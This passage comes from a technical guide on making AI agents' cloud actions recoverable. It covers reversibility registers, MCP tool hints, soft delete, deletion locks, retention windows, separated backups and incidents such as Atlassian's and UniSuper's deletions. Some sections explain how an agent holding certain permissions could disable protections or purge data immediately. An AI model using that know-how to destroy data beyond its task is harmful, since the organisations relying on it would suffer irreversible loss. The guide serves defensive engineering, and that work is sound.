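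Waghmare and Sufi found a similar dependence in web browsers, which matters for agents that work through a provider's website. They closed and reopened a tab containing unsaved text in a plain form. The Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested restored the text, but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. Similarly, their registry rates a general database write R4, although they reversed one in a test where they had saved the old values first.

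Their classifier handles this by giving each tool the class of its broadest effect, then lowering the class for particular arguments. They recommend that a rule that lowers the class recognise one specific safe form rather than check for dangerous words. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call a function that writes. An organisation can also lower a call to R1 by saving the state beforehand. If the save fails, the call keeps its original class.

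### A register of resources

An organisation can collect these facts in a register. The one below is an invented example for the order company. Each row describes one action by the agent's account under the company's current settings.

| Resource and action | Class | Evidence | Window | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database: delete it | R4 | A trial restore recovered orders only up to 02:00 | None for later orders | Database engineer |
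| Object store: delete a private invoice without naming a version | R1 | Versioning is on, and the agent's account restored a test file | 30 days, after which a lifecycle rule removes old versions | Finance systems engineer |
| Encryption key: delete the key to the backups | R3 | The security administrator cancelled the deletion of a test key; the agent's account could not | 7-day waiting period | Security administrator |
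| DNS record: point the shop's web address elsewhere | R3 | The old value is in the Terraform files, but the change takes the shop offline | No deadline, but some visitors get the wrong address for up to an hour after the fix | Network engineer |
| Log archive: delete last year's logs | R4 | A search found no second copy | None | Security administrator |
| Outgoing email: write to customers | R4 | The mail server delivers at once, and recipients keep their copies | None | Customer service manager |

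The evidence column should record recovery tests that someone has run, because expectations about recovery are often wrong, as Grigorev's were. Each test should use the agent's credentials and the route the agent would take, since an undo window may cover only one route, as Railway's did.

Better evidence can lower an action's class. If the order company's staff showed that they could retype a day's orders from the confirmation emails, deleting the database would drop from R4 to R3. Until they have tried this on a sample, the row should remain at R4.

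A row's classification can depend on another row or on a setting. The encryption key is tiny, but once its waiting period ends, nobody can read the backups, so they are as lost as if the agent had deleted them. If someone suspends versioning, an ordinary delete will permanently destroy any invoice uploaded from then on, so permission to change that setting needs its own row. The owner is responsible for noticing such changes and repeating the test.

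### Labels that come with a tool

Building a register takes work, and it would be convenient if tools came with reliable labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional hints, each either true or false, that the developer of a tool can set:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment. If it is missing, the default is false.
- `destructiveHint` means that the tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things. The default is true.
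- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool may interact with outside parties or systems. The default is true.

"Idempotent" has its usual meaning here, and the hint applies only to tools that can change something. *Revisable by Design* instead uses the word for actions that change nothing.

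According to a March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the most common use of the hints is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A harness might run a trusted read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. The hints are useful for this, but they don't indicate whether an inverse exists, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. A tool that deletes S3 objects has the same `destructiveHint` whether versioning is on or off, because the hint is part of the tool's definition and can't change with the arguments or the bucket. "Destructive" also doesn't mean the same as "irreversible", since publishing the customer list can't be undone even though it destroys nothing.

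A dishonest developer can also mark a tool that deletes data as read-only. The schema therefore says that clients, the programs that connect to MCP tools, should never base decisions on hints from untrusted servers. The blog post recommends relying on controls such as sandboxes and network rules for guarantees. It also says a working group is considering whether to evaluate some hints at run time, which could in principle let the hints reflect a call's arguments.

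Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) randomly sampled 400 npm servers in the official registry that run on the user's own machine. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started successfully, 58.8% had no hints. Developers tended to annotate all of a server's tools or none of them, with 72 servers having hints on every tool and 122 having none. The sample excluded hosted servers, which may differ.

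A harness that applies the defaults to unlabelled tools must treat even a tool that only reads the clock as possibly destructive. This is cautious, but it adds to the prompts that users already tend to approve without checking.

### How well the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and used AI assistance to assign each tool a draft class. They labelled 333 tools (62%) R0 and 115 (21%) R4. The other 88 are in the three middle classes.

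They then converted the tools' own hints into the same classes so they could compare the two. Read-only tools became R0. Any other tool became R4 if it could reach outsiders. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because the hints can't express compensation.

Comparable hints were available for 481 tools, and the hint and registry labels differed for 118 of them, or 24.5%. The hint's class was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. The overall agreement rate overstates how often the labels match for tools that change something, because 280 of the 363 matches are R0 tools. Among the 178 comparable tools that change something according to the registry, the labels matched for only 83, or 47%. Ten tools with read-only hints have R4 labels in the registry.

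A policy that requires approval at R2 and above would treat 61 of the tools differently if it used the hints instead of the registry's labels. It would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and require it for 41 that don't. Because the registry's labels are themselves drafts, these figures measure how often the two sets of labels disagree, not how often the hints are wrong.

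A review of those drafts gives some reason to doubt them. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 selected tools, including every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (51%), were higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
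| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The check was not independent, because Sufi knew the project and approved suggestions from an AI system in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion wrongly treated a browser search tool as harmless, overlooking an option that writes a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not present the 51% as a measure of accuracy. It isn't an estimate for the whole registry either, because the sample deliberately included so many tools from the middle classes. If the match rate within each class held throughout the registry, the overall figure would be about 74%.

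The R1 row matters most for deciding what an agent may do without asking. Only one of the 31 tools that the registry labels restorable kept that class in the review. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who can reverse it. Both depend on the organisation using the tool, so a general registry can't specify them. An organisation could reasonably adopt a published R4 label unchanged, but it should test every R1 label on its own systems before relying on it.

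### Tools and plans with several effects

A single tool can do several things, some easier to undo than others. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that classifies each tool by the kinds of effect it uses, such as writing files or reaching the network. Each kind has one of four undo guarantees, from strongest to weakest: read-only, reversible, "agent-reversible" (the harness can restore the agent's own state, but outsiders may have seen the change) and irreversible. A tool gets the weakest guarantee among its effects. One that edits a local file and then sends it to an outside website is therefore classed as irreversible, even though the harness can restore the file.

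A developer may declare a tool less undoable than this rule implies, but L3M refuses to start if the developer declares it more undoable. Even a valid guarantee that an edit can be undone is temporary, because the old contents of edited files stay in Git's storage only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

In L3M, an agent can use a tool without review if a person has limited the tool's reach in advance, for instance to a list of approved websites. This may be a sensible way to save people's attention, but it means that some unreviewed calls can't be undone.

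Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the same weakest-link idea to a sequence of calls. Their system gives each step u a recoverability score φ(u) between 0 and 1, using relations that a person has written down in advance, and gives the whole sequence π the lowest of these scores:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

Three steps scoring 1, 0.9 and 0 therefore score 0 together. An average would give 0.63 and hide the irreversible step, as the reversibility ratio can. However, the minimum doesn't account for accumulated losses. If an agent mistakenly starts ten servers at $20 each, the weakest class is R2, the same as for one server, but the bill is $200. A limit on total loss has to add up costs as well as check the worst class.

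Blocking calls by score can also lower task performance. Kang and colleagues refused any change that scored below 0.8 in simulated customer service tasks. Average task scores rose in eight of 18 combinations of model and industry, mostly for weaker models, but gpt-oss-120B's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task scores do not measure how much harm the blocking prevented, but these results suggest that a rule against every hard-to-reverse action would stop much useful work.

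### Reversibility is not severity

A class describes whether and how an organisation can recover, but not how much harm it suffers in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi, Eisenach and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all warn against treating their labels as a measure of safety. In Google's example, an email provider recovered all of its users' mail, but many users had left by then.

Suppose the order company's agent changes the shop's DNS record at 22:00 and nobody notices until 08:00. The network engineer restores the old value in a minute. At ten orders an hour and $50 an order, the company has missed up to $5,000 in sales, although some customers may come back later. If the agent instead sends one customer a second copy of a receipt, that email is R4 because nobody can recall it, but it costs the company almost nothing. A policy based on class alone would put stricter controls on the receipt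 than on the DNS record.

The register therefore needs an estimate of harm next to each class. For anything recoverable, this is the cost per hour until recovery plus the cost of repair. For anything irreversible, it is the value of what the company would lose or the damage a disclosure would do. With those figures, the order company could reasonably authorise the agent in advance to send receipts from a fixed template, but require approval for every DNS change.

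## Deletion locks, soft delete and retention windows

A resource's class in the register can improve without changing the agent. The order company's database is R4 because a single request can delete it along with the day's orders, and most cloud providers have settings that would prevent this. With a deletion lock or soft delete, destroying the data takes another step, and the company can deny the agent permission for that step.

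### From live to purged

A resource with a deletion lock and soft delete can be live, locked, soft-deleted or purged (permanently destroyed). A Google Cloud project, which holds a customer's servers, databases and files, can go through all four states. Google calls a lock on a project a lien, and it blocks deletion until someone removes it, according to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*. Without a lien, a deletion request shuts the project down at once, but the owners have 30 days to restore it, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. Google's *Cloud Resource Manager API . liens* documents the permission for liens.

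| Change of state | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Live to locked, or back | `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens` |
| Live to soft-deleted | `resourcemanager.projects.delete` |
| Soft-deleted to live | `resourcemanager.projects.undelete` |
| Soft-deleted to purged | No permission, only the passing of 30 days |

An agent with only the `delete` permission can shut down an unlocked project, but it can't remove a lien or shorten the 30 days. It also can't restore the project, so for that agent the deletion is R3. The company could grant it the `undelete` permission at little risk, because restoring a project destroys nothing. Someone would still have to reconnect the restored project's billing account, and some services may take up to 36 hours to work fully, nine times the order company's four-hour RTO.

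Some services also let customers purge early. Google's API design standard allows an "expunge" method, which destroys a resource immediately. Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and encryption keys, has a purge operation with its own permission. Microsoft suggests giving the delete and purge permissions to different people, so that immediate loss requires two people.

### What the providers offer

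| Feature | Default | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: S3 versioning | Off | Until a lifecycle rule or a request naming the version removes it | Files in one bucket |
| AWS: S3 Object Lock | No lock | A fixed or variable period, or a legal hold with no end date | Individual file versions |
| AWS: RDS deletion protection | On, if someone created the database in the console | Until someone turns it off | One database server or cluster |
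| AWS: KMS waiting period | 30 days | 7–30 days | One encryption key |
| AWS: Secrets Manager recovery window | 30 days | 7–30 days, or none | One stored password or other secret |
| AWS: Recycle Bin | No rules, so nothing | 1–7 days for disks, 1–365 for snapshots and machine images | Resources that match a rule in one region |
| Google Cloud: storage soft delete | 7 days | 7–90 days, or 0 for none | Deleted or overwritten files, and deleted buckets |
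| Google Cloud: project recovery | 30 days | Fixed | Most resources in a project |
| Google Cloud: project lien | None on most projects | Until someone removes it | Deletion of the project |
| Azure: Key Vault soft delete | 90 days | 7–90 days, chosen when creating the vault | The vault and its contents |
| Azure: Key Vault purge protection | Off | Same as soft delete | The vault and its contents |
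| Azure: resource lock | None | Until someone removes it | A subscription, resource group or resource |
| Terraform: `prevent_destroy` | Off | While it remains in the configuration | One resource, against Terraform only |

RDS is AWS's managed database service. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deletion protection is on by default for databases that people create in the console, AWS's website for managing an account. Agents usually create databases through the API or Terraform, so the company should check the setting on each one. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) confirms that the protection, once on, applies in the console, the command-line program and the API, whereas Railway's original 48-hour window did not cover every route.

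If the protection is off, the deletion request specifies whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups. An agent that declines both leaves only manual snapshots and any copies in other regions. AWS tells customers who delete a database by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. This is consistent with Grigorev's experience, but it is too weak an assurance to move the order company's database from R4 to R3.

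KMS, AWS's service for encryption keys, waits at least seven days before deleting a key. Nothing can encrypt or decrypt with the key during that time, so a mistaken deletion often causes errors while someone can still cancel it. AWS recommends setting an alarm for attempts to use such a key, but if the key protects only backups, there may be no attempt for months. AWS suggests that customers who are unsure about deleting a key disable it instead, since they can enable it again.

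Recycle Bin keeps deleted virtual disks, snapshots and machine images, but not RDS databases. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that customers must write retention rules for each region. A rule that covers a whole region can exempt resources with a particular tag. If the order company exempts everything tagged "temporary", and an agent puts that tag on the wrong disk before deleting it, the disk is deleted immediately and can't be restored from Recycle Bin.

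Cloud Storage, Google's counterpart to S3, also keeps files that someone overwrites, which is useful because overwriting was the most common harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Google Cloud charges for storing soft-deleted files and suggests putting temporary data in a separate bucket with soft delete off. It also warns that soft delete can't restore the files if someone deletes the whole project. Its page on restoring projects suggests there may be a short time to recover them, giving seven days as an example of how soon stored files may be deleted. A planner should assume the files can't be restored and put a lien on the project.

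Restoring a soft-deleted resource may not bring back everything that was deleted with it. Deleting an Azure key vault also deletes the role assignments that grant access to it, and Microsoft notes that recovering the vault doesn't recreate them. An application may therefore still be unable to read its passwords after the vault is recovered.

Terraform stops with an error if a plan would destroy a resource whose configuration contains `prevent_destroy = true`. If an agent removes the whole block describing the order database, it also removes this setting, and the next apply can delete the database. The setting also has no effect on commands sent directly to the provider. It might have stopped the destroy command in Grigorev's case if the configuration in the working directory still described the course database.

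### Protections the agent could switch off

A retention window offers little protection if the agent can skip it. AWS's *delete-secret* describes an option, `--force-delete-without-recovery`, that destroys a secret with no recovery window. It needs only the permission for an ordinary deletion, so any agent that can delete a secret can also destroy it permanently. Railway gives customers 48 hours to reverse a project deletion, but its *Changelog #0230* (2025) also introduced a "force delete" that ends the wait.

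Other protections take two requests to defeat. An agent with permission to modify and delete an RDS database can turn off its deletion protection without interrupting the service, then delete it. In Google's Cloud Storage, an agent with the `storage.buckets.update` permission can set a bucket's soft-delete window to zero and then delete the files. Files deleted before that change keep their original window and can still be recovered until it ends.

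An organisation can use a company-wide policy on permitted retention windows to stop anyone from setting the window to zero. In the forum thread *'604800' violates constraint 'constraints/storage.softDeletePolicySeconds'*, KunalSapkal could not create a bucket with the default window of 604,800 seconds (seven days). A reply attributed this to a longer minimum that the company had set.

S3 Object Lock has two retention modes. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that in governance mode, accounts with a special permission can delete a locked file version if their request includes a bypass header. The console adds this header automatically, so a person with the permission may not notice the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its retention period, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account.

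These are the protections that no customer role can cut short, with the gaps that remain:

| Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock in compliance mode | Deleting the AWS account deletes the files |
| Key Vault purge protection | The window may be as short as 7 days |
| KMS waiting period | Whoever requests the deletion can choose 7 days instead of 30 |
| Disks and snapshots already in Recycle Bin | A matching rule must exist before the deletion |
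| Files already soft-deleted in Google's Cloud Storage | Deleting the project makes them unrecoverable |

Microsoft states that nobody, including Microsoft, can disable or override purge protection once it is on. A locked Recycle Bin retention rule can be unlocked, but nobody can change it until 7 to 30 days later, according to AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule to prevent it from being updated*.

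Strong locks also carry a risk, because a mistaken one is hard to undo. An agent that sets a ten-year compliance lock on a large temporary file commits the company to ten years of storage charges. AWS lets customers cap the retention period in a bucket's policy, and the order company should do so before letting an agent set locks.

An agent that doesn't manage these protections should have none of the following permissions:

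- **S3:** `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention`, `s3:PutObjectRetention`, `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` and `s3:PutBucketObjectLockConfiguration`, as well as permission to delete versions or change versioning and lifecycle rules.
- **Other AWS services:** `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, `secretsmanager:DeleteSecret`, `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` (which AWS's *schedule_key_deletion* requires), and permission to unlock, change or delete Recycle Bin rules.
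- **Google Cloud:** `storage.buckets.update`, `resourcemanager.projects.delete` and `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens`.
- **Azure:** the Key Vault purge permission and `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*`. The Owner and User Access Administrator roles can both remove locks.

Everyday work also requires some of these permissions. An agent that resizes the order database needs `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, which would also let it turn off deletion protection. The company can grant that permission but withhold `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, so that the agent could not delete the database even after turning off the lock.

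Broad roles can undo this work. A Google Cloud project owner can remove a lien and then delete the project, so running the agent under an owner's account would make most of the list above irrelevant. To guard against this, Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes a procedure in which several people must approve temporary access before anyone can remove a lien.

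### What a lock on the server misses

Deletion protection on the order company's database server blocks requests to delete the server, but not commands that users run in the database. If the agent logs in and runs `DROP TABLE orders`, the server deletes the table even though deletion protection is on.

Cloud providers distinguish between the control plane, which creates, configures and deletes resources, and the data plane, through which applications use them. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* explains that Azure's locks apply only to the control plane. Even a read-only lock on a database server doesn't stop users from deleting the data inside. In Azure's shared file storage, a lock blocks requests to delete a file share through the control plane but not through the data plane.

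The company has to use the database's own permissions to control what the agent can delete inside it. The agent's login should not own the tables, because owners can generally drop them. Withholding `DROP` isn't enough if the login can still run `DELETE`, since a `DELETE` with no condition empties the table. For cancelled orders, the company could build soft delete into the application by adding a column that marks an order as deleted and letting the agent's login change that column but not remove rows.

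If an agent sends an ordinary delete request for a file under Object Lock, S3 keeps the contents but hides the file behind a delete marker. The company loses no data, though it may have some downtime.

Locks can also interfere with normal operations, so an organisation should test them first. On Azure, a read-only lock on a resource group prevents anyone from starting the virtual machines in it. A delete lock on the resource group that holds Azure Backup's restore points stops the service from deleting old restore points to make room for new ones, so backups fail once it reaches its limit of 18.

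### How long the window should be

If W is the length of the retention window, D the time to detect a deletion and R the time to respond, soft delete helps only when

W > D + R

R ends when someone has restored the data or copied it somewhere it won't expire. It includes the time it takes to find someone with permission to do so.

Suppose the order company's agent deletes a bucket of product photographs at 18:00 on Friday, and the retention window is 48 hours. The website uses its own cached copies, so nobody notices until staff return at 09:00 on Monday, which makes D 63 hours. The window closed 15 hours earlier, at 18:00 on Sunday, so the photographs are lost. If it takes four hours to find the right administrator and start the restore, the window has to be longer than 67 hours. To cover a three-day weekend, it has to be longer than 91 hours.

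AWS says the unlock delay for Recycle Bin rules should be longer than a customer takes to identify and respond to a security breach, and suggests estimating that time from past incidents. Microsoft likewise says Key Vault's default retention period is 90 days to give users time to notice an accidental deletion.

D depends on how often someone uses the data. The register gives the order company's invoices a 30-day window, but if the accountant opens them only at the end of each month, a file that an agent deletes on 1 October may go unnoticed until 31 October. Adding one day to respond brings the total to 31 days, so the window is too short. An auditor may look at the log archive only once a year, while the maximum window in Key Vault and Cloud Storage is 90 days. For data used this rarely, the company needs a deletion lock or an immediate alert for every deletion.

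An alert can reduce D from days to minutes, but only if it reaches someone who is working. If the alert about the photographs goes to an inbox that nobody reads at the weekend, D is still 63 hours.

When several resources depend on each other, the shortest window applies. The order company might keep encrypted files for 90 days after deletion, but if an agent also schedules their encryption key for deletion with a seven-day wait, the files become unreadable after about a week. Machine images need their snapshots, so AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* tells customers to keep the snapshots at least as long as the images.

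Planners should also check when each retention period starts. Google's storage window starts at deletion, but a fixed Object Lock period starts when someone uploads the file. With a 30-day lock, nobody can destroy an invoice during its first 30 days, but on day 31 an agent with permission to delete versions can destroy it immediately, so W is then zero.

Object Lock's variable retention solves this. The customer places an "event hold" on the file and chooses a duration, such as 30 days. The file stays locked while the hold is on and for 30 days after someone releases it, however old the file is. AWS suggests this arrangement as a recovery window against accidental deletion and ransomware.

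### Why Google recommends soft delete

Google's book on running large services presents soft deletion as the first of three layers of defence against data loss, alongside backups and regular checks for damaged data. Besides the software bugs mentioned earlier, Google cites users who delete data by accident and hijackers who empty an account before using it to send spam. In all these cases, undeleting the data is quicker than restoring a backup.

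The book recommends a different form of soft delete for each source of error. A trash folder that users can empty themselves protects mainly against their own mistakes. When a user empties the trash, the application marks the items as deleted but lets administrators reach them, which protects against developers' mistakes. A cloud provider can add "lazy deletion", keeping data in its storage system for up to a few weeks after the customer's application deletes it. An agent that works through a user's account can probably empty the trash, so only the other two forms protect against its mistakes.

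Google reports that people notice most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days, and it sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data for longer. This figure comes from consumer products with many users who look at their data often. An archive that nobody opens may need a longer window. Google's hardest recoveries involved slow damage that people discovered weeks or months after a bug's release. It relies on backups and daily checks for those cases.

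The book also advises building soft delete into the storage service, so that developers who don't know the system can't accidentally bypass it with new code. If soft delete is only a convention in the order company's application, an agent's clean-up script may likewise delete the rows directly. Google warns against relying on revision history to protect against deletion, because in some systems deleting an item also erases its history.

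### Atlassian's deleted sites

In April 2022, a script run by Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, permanently deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. A site holds all the Atlassian products that a customer uses, and the deletions affected 775 customers. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the kind of mistake described in Atlassian's review of the incident (Atlassian, 2022).

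The company wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion gave the team running the script the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. The API accepted either kind and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without a warning. Reviewers had checked which API the script called but not the IDs. A test in staging could not reveal the error, because those IDs did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites had gone well, but it used a list made before the misunderstanding, with the correct IDs.

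The script also had two modes. TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer as saying that one mode marked data for deletion, for everyday work where Atlassian might need to recover it. The other deleted data permanently, which legal compliance sometimes required. Whoever ran the script used both the wrong IDs and the permanent mode. Even with the wrong IDs, the outage would probably have been much shorter in the everyday mode.

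Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the sites were deleted through a standard procedure. Atlassian first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the deletions began. Many other customers couldn't report the problem, since the support form required a valid site address and the script had deleted those too. It had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian spent days working out whom to contact.

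The company had backups going back 30 days and could restore one site at a time, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds. Its first method, building a new site for each deleted one, took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. Engineers then developed what was in effect an undelete function while the outage continued. It recreated the deleted records under their old IDs, which removed more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site.

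All customers had their sites back by 18 April, with at most five minutes of data missing. Atlassian met its RPO of one hour but missed its RTO. It found the cause 75 minutes after the first deletion, so D was very short, but R was almost two weeks. A seven-day retention window would have closed before Atlassian restored most of the sites, unless staff had extended it in time.

Afterwards, Atlassian blocked bulk deletion of sites and committed to soft-deleting all customer data before destroying it. It also decided that staff must test restoring the data before running any such deletion in production. In a November follow-up, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete data and was preparing to add a delay to the deletion of whole sites.

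### Keeping data that someone has a right to erase

Atlassian's script had a permanent mode because organisations sometimes have a legal duty to destroy data, which seems to conflict with soft delete. Google's book calls lazy deletion impractical for systems that must guarantee destruction within a reasonable time.

The best-known duty of this kind is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 requires an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on request if one of several grounds applies, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include data that another law obliges the organisation to keep. The order company may therefore have to keep a customer's invoices for the tax authorities while erasing the same customer's marketing profile. Under Article 12, the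 company normally has one month to tell the customer what it has done.

Article 17 does not mention backups. Article 32 of the same regulation requires security measures, including the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident. An organisation that avoided the conflict by keeping no recoverable copies could therefore be in breach of Article 32.

Regulators have mostly sought a practical compromise. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises that a valid erasure request covers backups as well as live systems, but accepts that data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule. Until then, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", meaning not used for any other purpose, and tell the person clearly what will happen to it. Denmark's regulator is somewhat stricter, expecting organisations to erase data from backups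 where technically possible and otherwise to make sure that erased data doesn't return after a restore.

This guidance is about backups. Soft-deleted data is harder to describe as beyond use when an administrator can restore it with one click, so a short retention window and tight access matter more for it. A ninety-day window would be difficult to justify for data that a customer has asked to have erased, even if it is sensible for encryption keys.

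The simplest approach is to give every copy an expiry date and add up the retention periods. Suppose the order company soft-deletes a customer's record on 1 March and purges it 30 days later, on 31 March. A backup from 30 March still contains the record, and if the company keeps backups for 30 days, the last copy disappears on 29 April. The company should therefore tell the customer that erasure takes 60 days, not 30. It also needs a list of erased customer numbers, stored apart from the backups, so that it can repeat the erasures after restoring an old copy.

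Old versions need expiry dates too. *Data retention in a distributed system*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), points out that changing a phone number amounts to deleting the old one and adding a new one. With versioning on, the old number stays in storage until a rule removes it. The article also describes how a deletion can fail in a large system when the queue that carries deletion notices to other services runs out of space. The company should therefore check that a purge has happened.

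The company can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. When a customer asks for erasure, the company destroys that customer's key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups and under Object Lock. This is particularly useful in compliance mode, where nobody can delete the files before the retention period ends. The company should take legal advice on whether its regulator accepts unreadable data as erased. It also has to record which key belongs to which customer, because AWS KMS does not track which data a key has encrypted.

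The company has to back up per-customer keys, or one failed disk could make all its customers' data unreadable. Those backups must expire quickly so that an erased customer's key does not survive in them. An agent that can delete keys could destroy every copy of a customer's data with one request. The company should therefore separate purging from everyday deletion, which Atlassian's script did not do. A small program that only handles confirmed erasure requests could hold the permission to destroy keys, with the agent limited to submitting requests for a person to confirm.

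## Backups and snapshots that the agent cannot destroy

Soft delete allows recovery for days after a deletion. If nobody notices the deletion in time, or the resource had no retention window, the company needs a copy stored elsewhere, but many copies are less separate from the original than they look.

If a provider deletes a database's snapshots along with the database, those snapshots protect against bad writes but not against deletion. Suppose the order company's agent tries to correct one customer's address but leaves out the condition that picks the customer, so every customer gets the same address. Last night's snapshot still has the old addresses. If the agent deletes the database instead, the same request deletes the snapshot too. This is how PocketOS lost every recent backup it could see.

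### What RDS keeps when someone deletes a database

RDS has several kinds of backup, and they behave differently when someone deletes the database.

| Copy | What happens on deletion | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups | RDS deletes those in the same region, unless the request retains them | With the database |
| Retained automated backups | RDS keeps them, and the customer can restore any moment they cover | Gradually, over the retention period in force at deletion |
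| Manual snapshots | Nothing | Never |
| Final snapshot | RDS makes it before deleting the database, unless the request skips it | Never |

According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, an API request to delete a database instance also removes its automated backups unless the request specifies otherwise. AWS takes a final snapshot by default, but the request must supply a name for it. An agent that omits the name can correct the request by adding one or by skipping the snapshot, and AWS's own sample request skips it. An agent that copies either of AWS's two sample deletion commands for the command line will keep either a final snapshot or the automated backups, but not both. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot even when keeping the automated backups, because those eventually expire.

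RDS can't take a final snapshot of a database that isn't in its normal "available" state, and it will delete a failed database only if the request skips the snapshot. An agent may decide to delete and recreate a database because it is broken, so the database needs a copy made before it failed.

An agent can also destroy RDS backups without deleting the database. AWS's *Deleting a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* explains that setting the backup retention period to zero deletes the automated snapshots. This change requires only `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, so an agent that can resize the order database but not delete it could still remove its automated backups. Manual snapshots and retained backups have their own delete operations, so the company should also withhold `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot` and `rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup`.

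Backups can also stop by accident. RDS makes automated backups only while a database is in the available state, and AWS's *Introduction to backups* gives a full disk as an example of what can take it out of that state. If an agent fills the disk with debugging output on Friday, there may be no backup from the weekend.

Many companies schedule their backups through AWS Backup, a separate service that covers several AWS products. AWS's *Amazon Relational Database Service backups* explains that RDS treats AWS Backup's periodic snapshots as manual and its continuous backups as automated. A company that relies on continuous backups should delete a disposable database to see which backups remain.

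### Four kinds of separation

A manual snapshot survives the deletion of its database, but an agent with the right permission can delete the snapshot in its next call. An independent backup must also survive an agent's attempt to delete it. Four kinds of separation are worth checking individually, because a copy can have one without the others.

| Separation | Example | A failure it survives | A failure it does not survive |
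|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle: deleting the original leaves the copy | A manual snapshot | The agent deletes the database | The agent then deletes old snapshots to save money |
| Credentials: the agent's principal cannot delete the copy | A snapshot that only a backup administrator can delete | The agent tries to delete every snapshot it can find | Someone closes the whole account |
| Account: the copy is in another account at the same provider | A copy in a second AWS account | An intruder takes over the production account | The provider suspends all the company's accounts |
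| Provider: another company stores the copy | A nightly export to a second cloud | The first provider deletes the company's data | Damaged data replaces every good version before anyone notices |

A copy at a second provider has no separation of credentials if the agent can read a file that contains its password. The agent could then delete both the original and the copy in one session.

Separate accounts don't help much when the provider is at fault. At about 22:20 UTC on 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the production account of Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an automated action affecting many accounts caused the suspension, and that individual customers got no warning. Google restored Railway's access within minutes, but the last of Railway's disks did not come back until 23:54, and the outage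 lasted about eight hours. Railway reports no lost data, but for an hour and a half it could not have relied on a backup stored on those disks. Running its databases in several of Google's zones, which are separate sites within a region, did not help because all the zones were under the same account.

### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

Two years earlier, Google had deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. In early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to create one of UniSuper's private clouds, a group of virtual machines that ran many of the fund's systems, and left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the tool then set the private cloud to be deleted automatically after one year. Google warns customers before deletions they have requested,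 but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it got no warning. The Stack's *Google praises UniSuper’s CIO after GCP error* dates the deletion to 2 May 2024.

In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two "geographies" and that the deletion had removed both. Google's later report places the private cloud in two zones of a single region, not in two distant regions as "geographies" suggests, and UniSuper now refers readers to that report for clarification. Greater distance would probably not have saved the second copy, because both copies belonged to one subscription and Google's system deleted everything in it. Duplicates of this kind protect against a fire or a power failure at one site.

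UniSuper credits the recovery to backups with another service provider, which it says minimised data loss. Google Cloud credits backups in Cloud Storage, along with third-party backup software. Neither company says how much data came from each source.

A commentator in IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) draws the usual lesson that customers should keep backups with more than one cloud provider. This is good advice, and UniSuper's outside copies evidently helped. However, its Cloud Storage backups also survived, although they were with the same provider and in the same region as the deleted systems, because deleting the private cloud did not delete them. UniSuper could not have known in advance that Google's mistake would leave those backups intact, and a second provider also guards against a mistake that deletes them.

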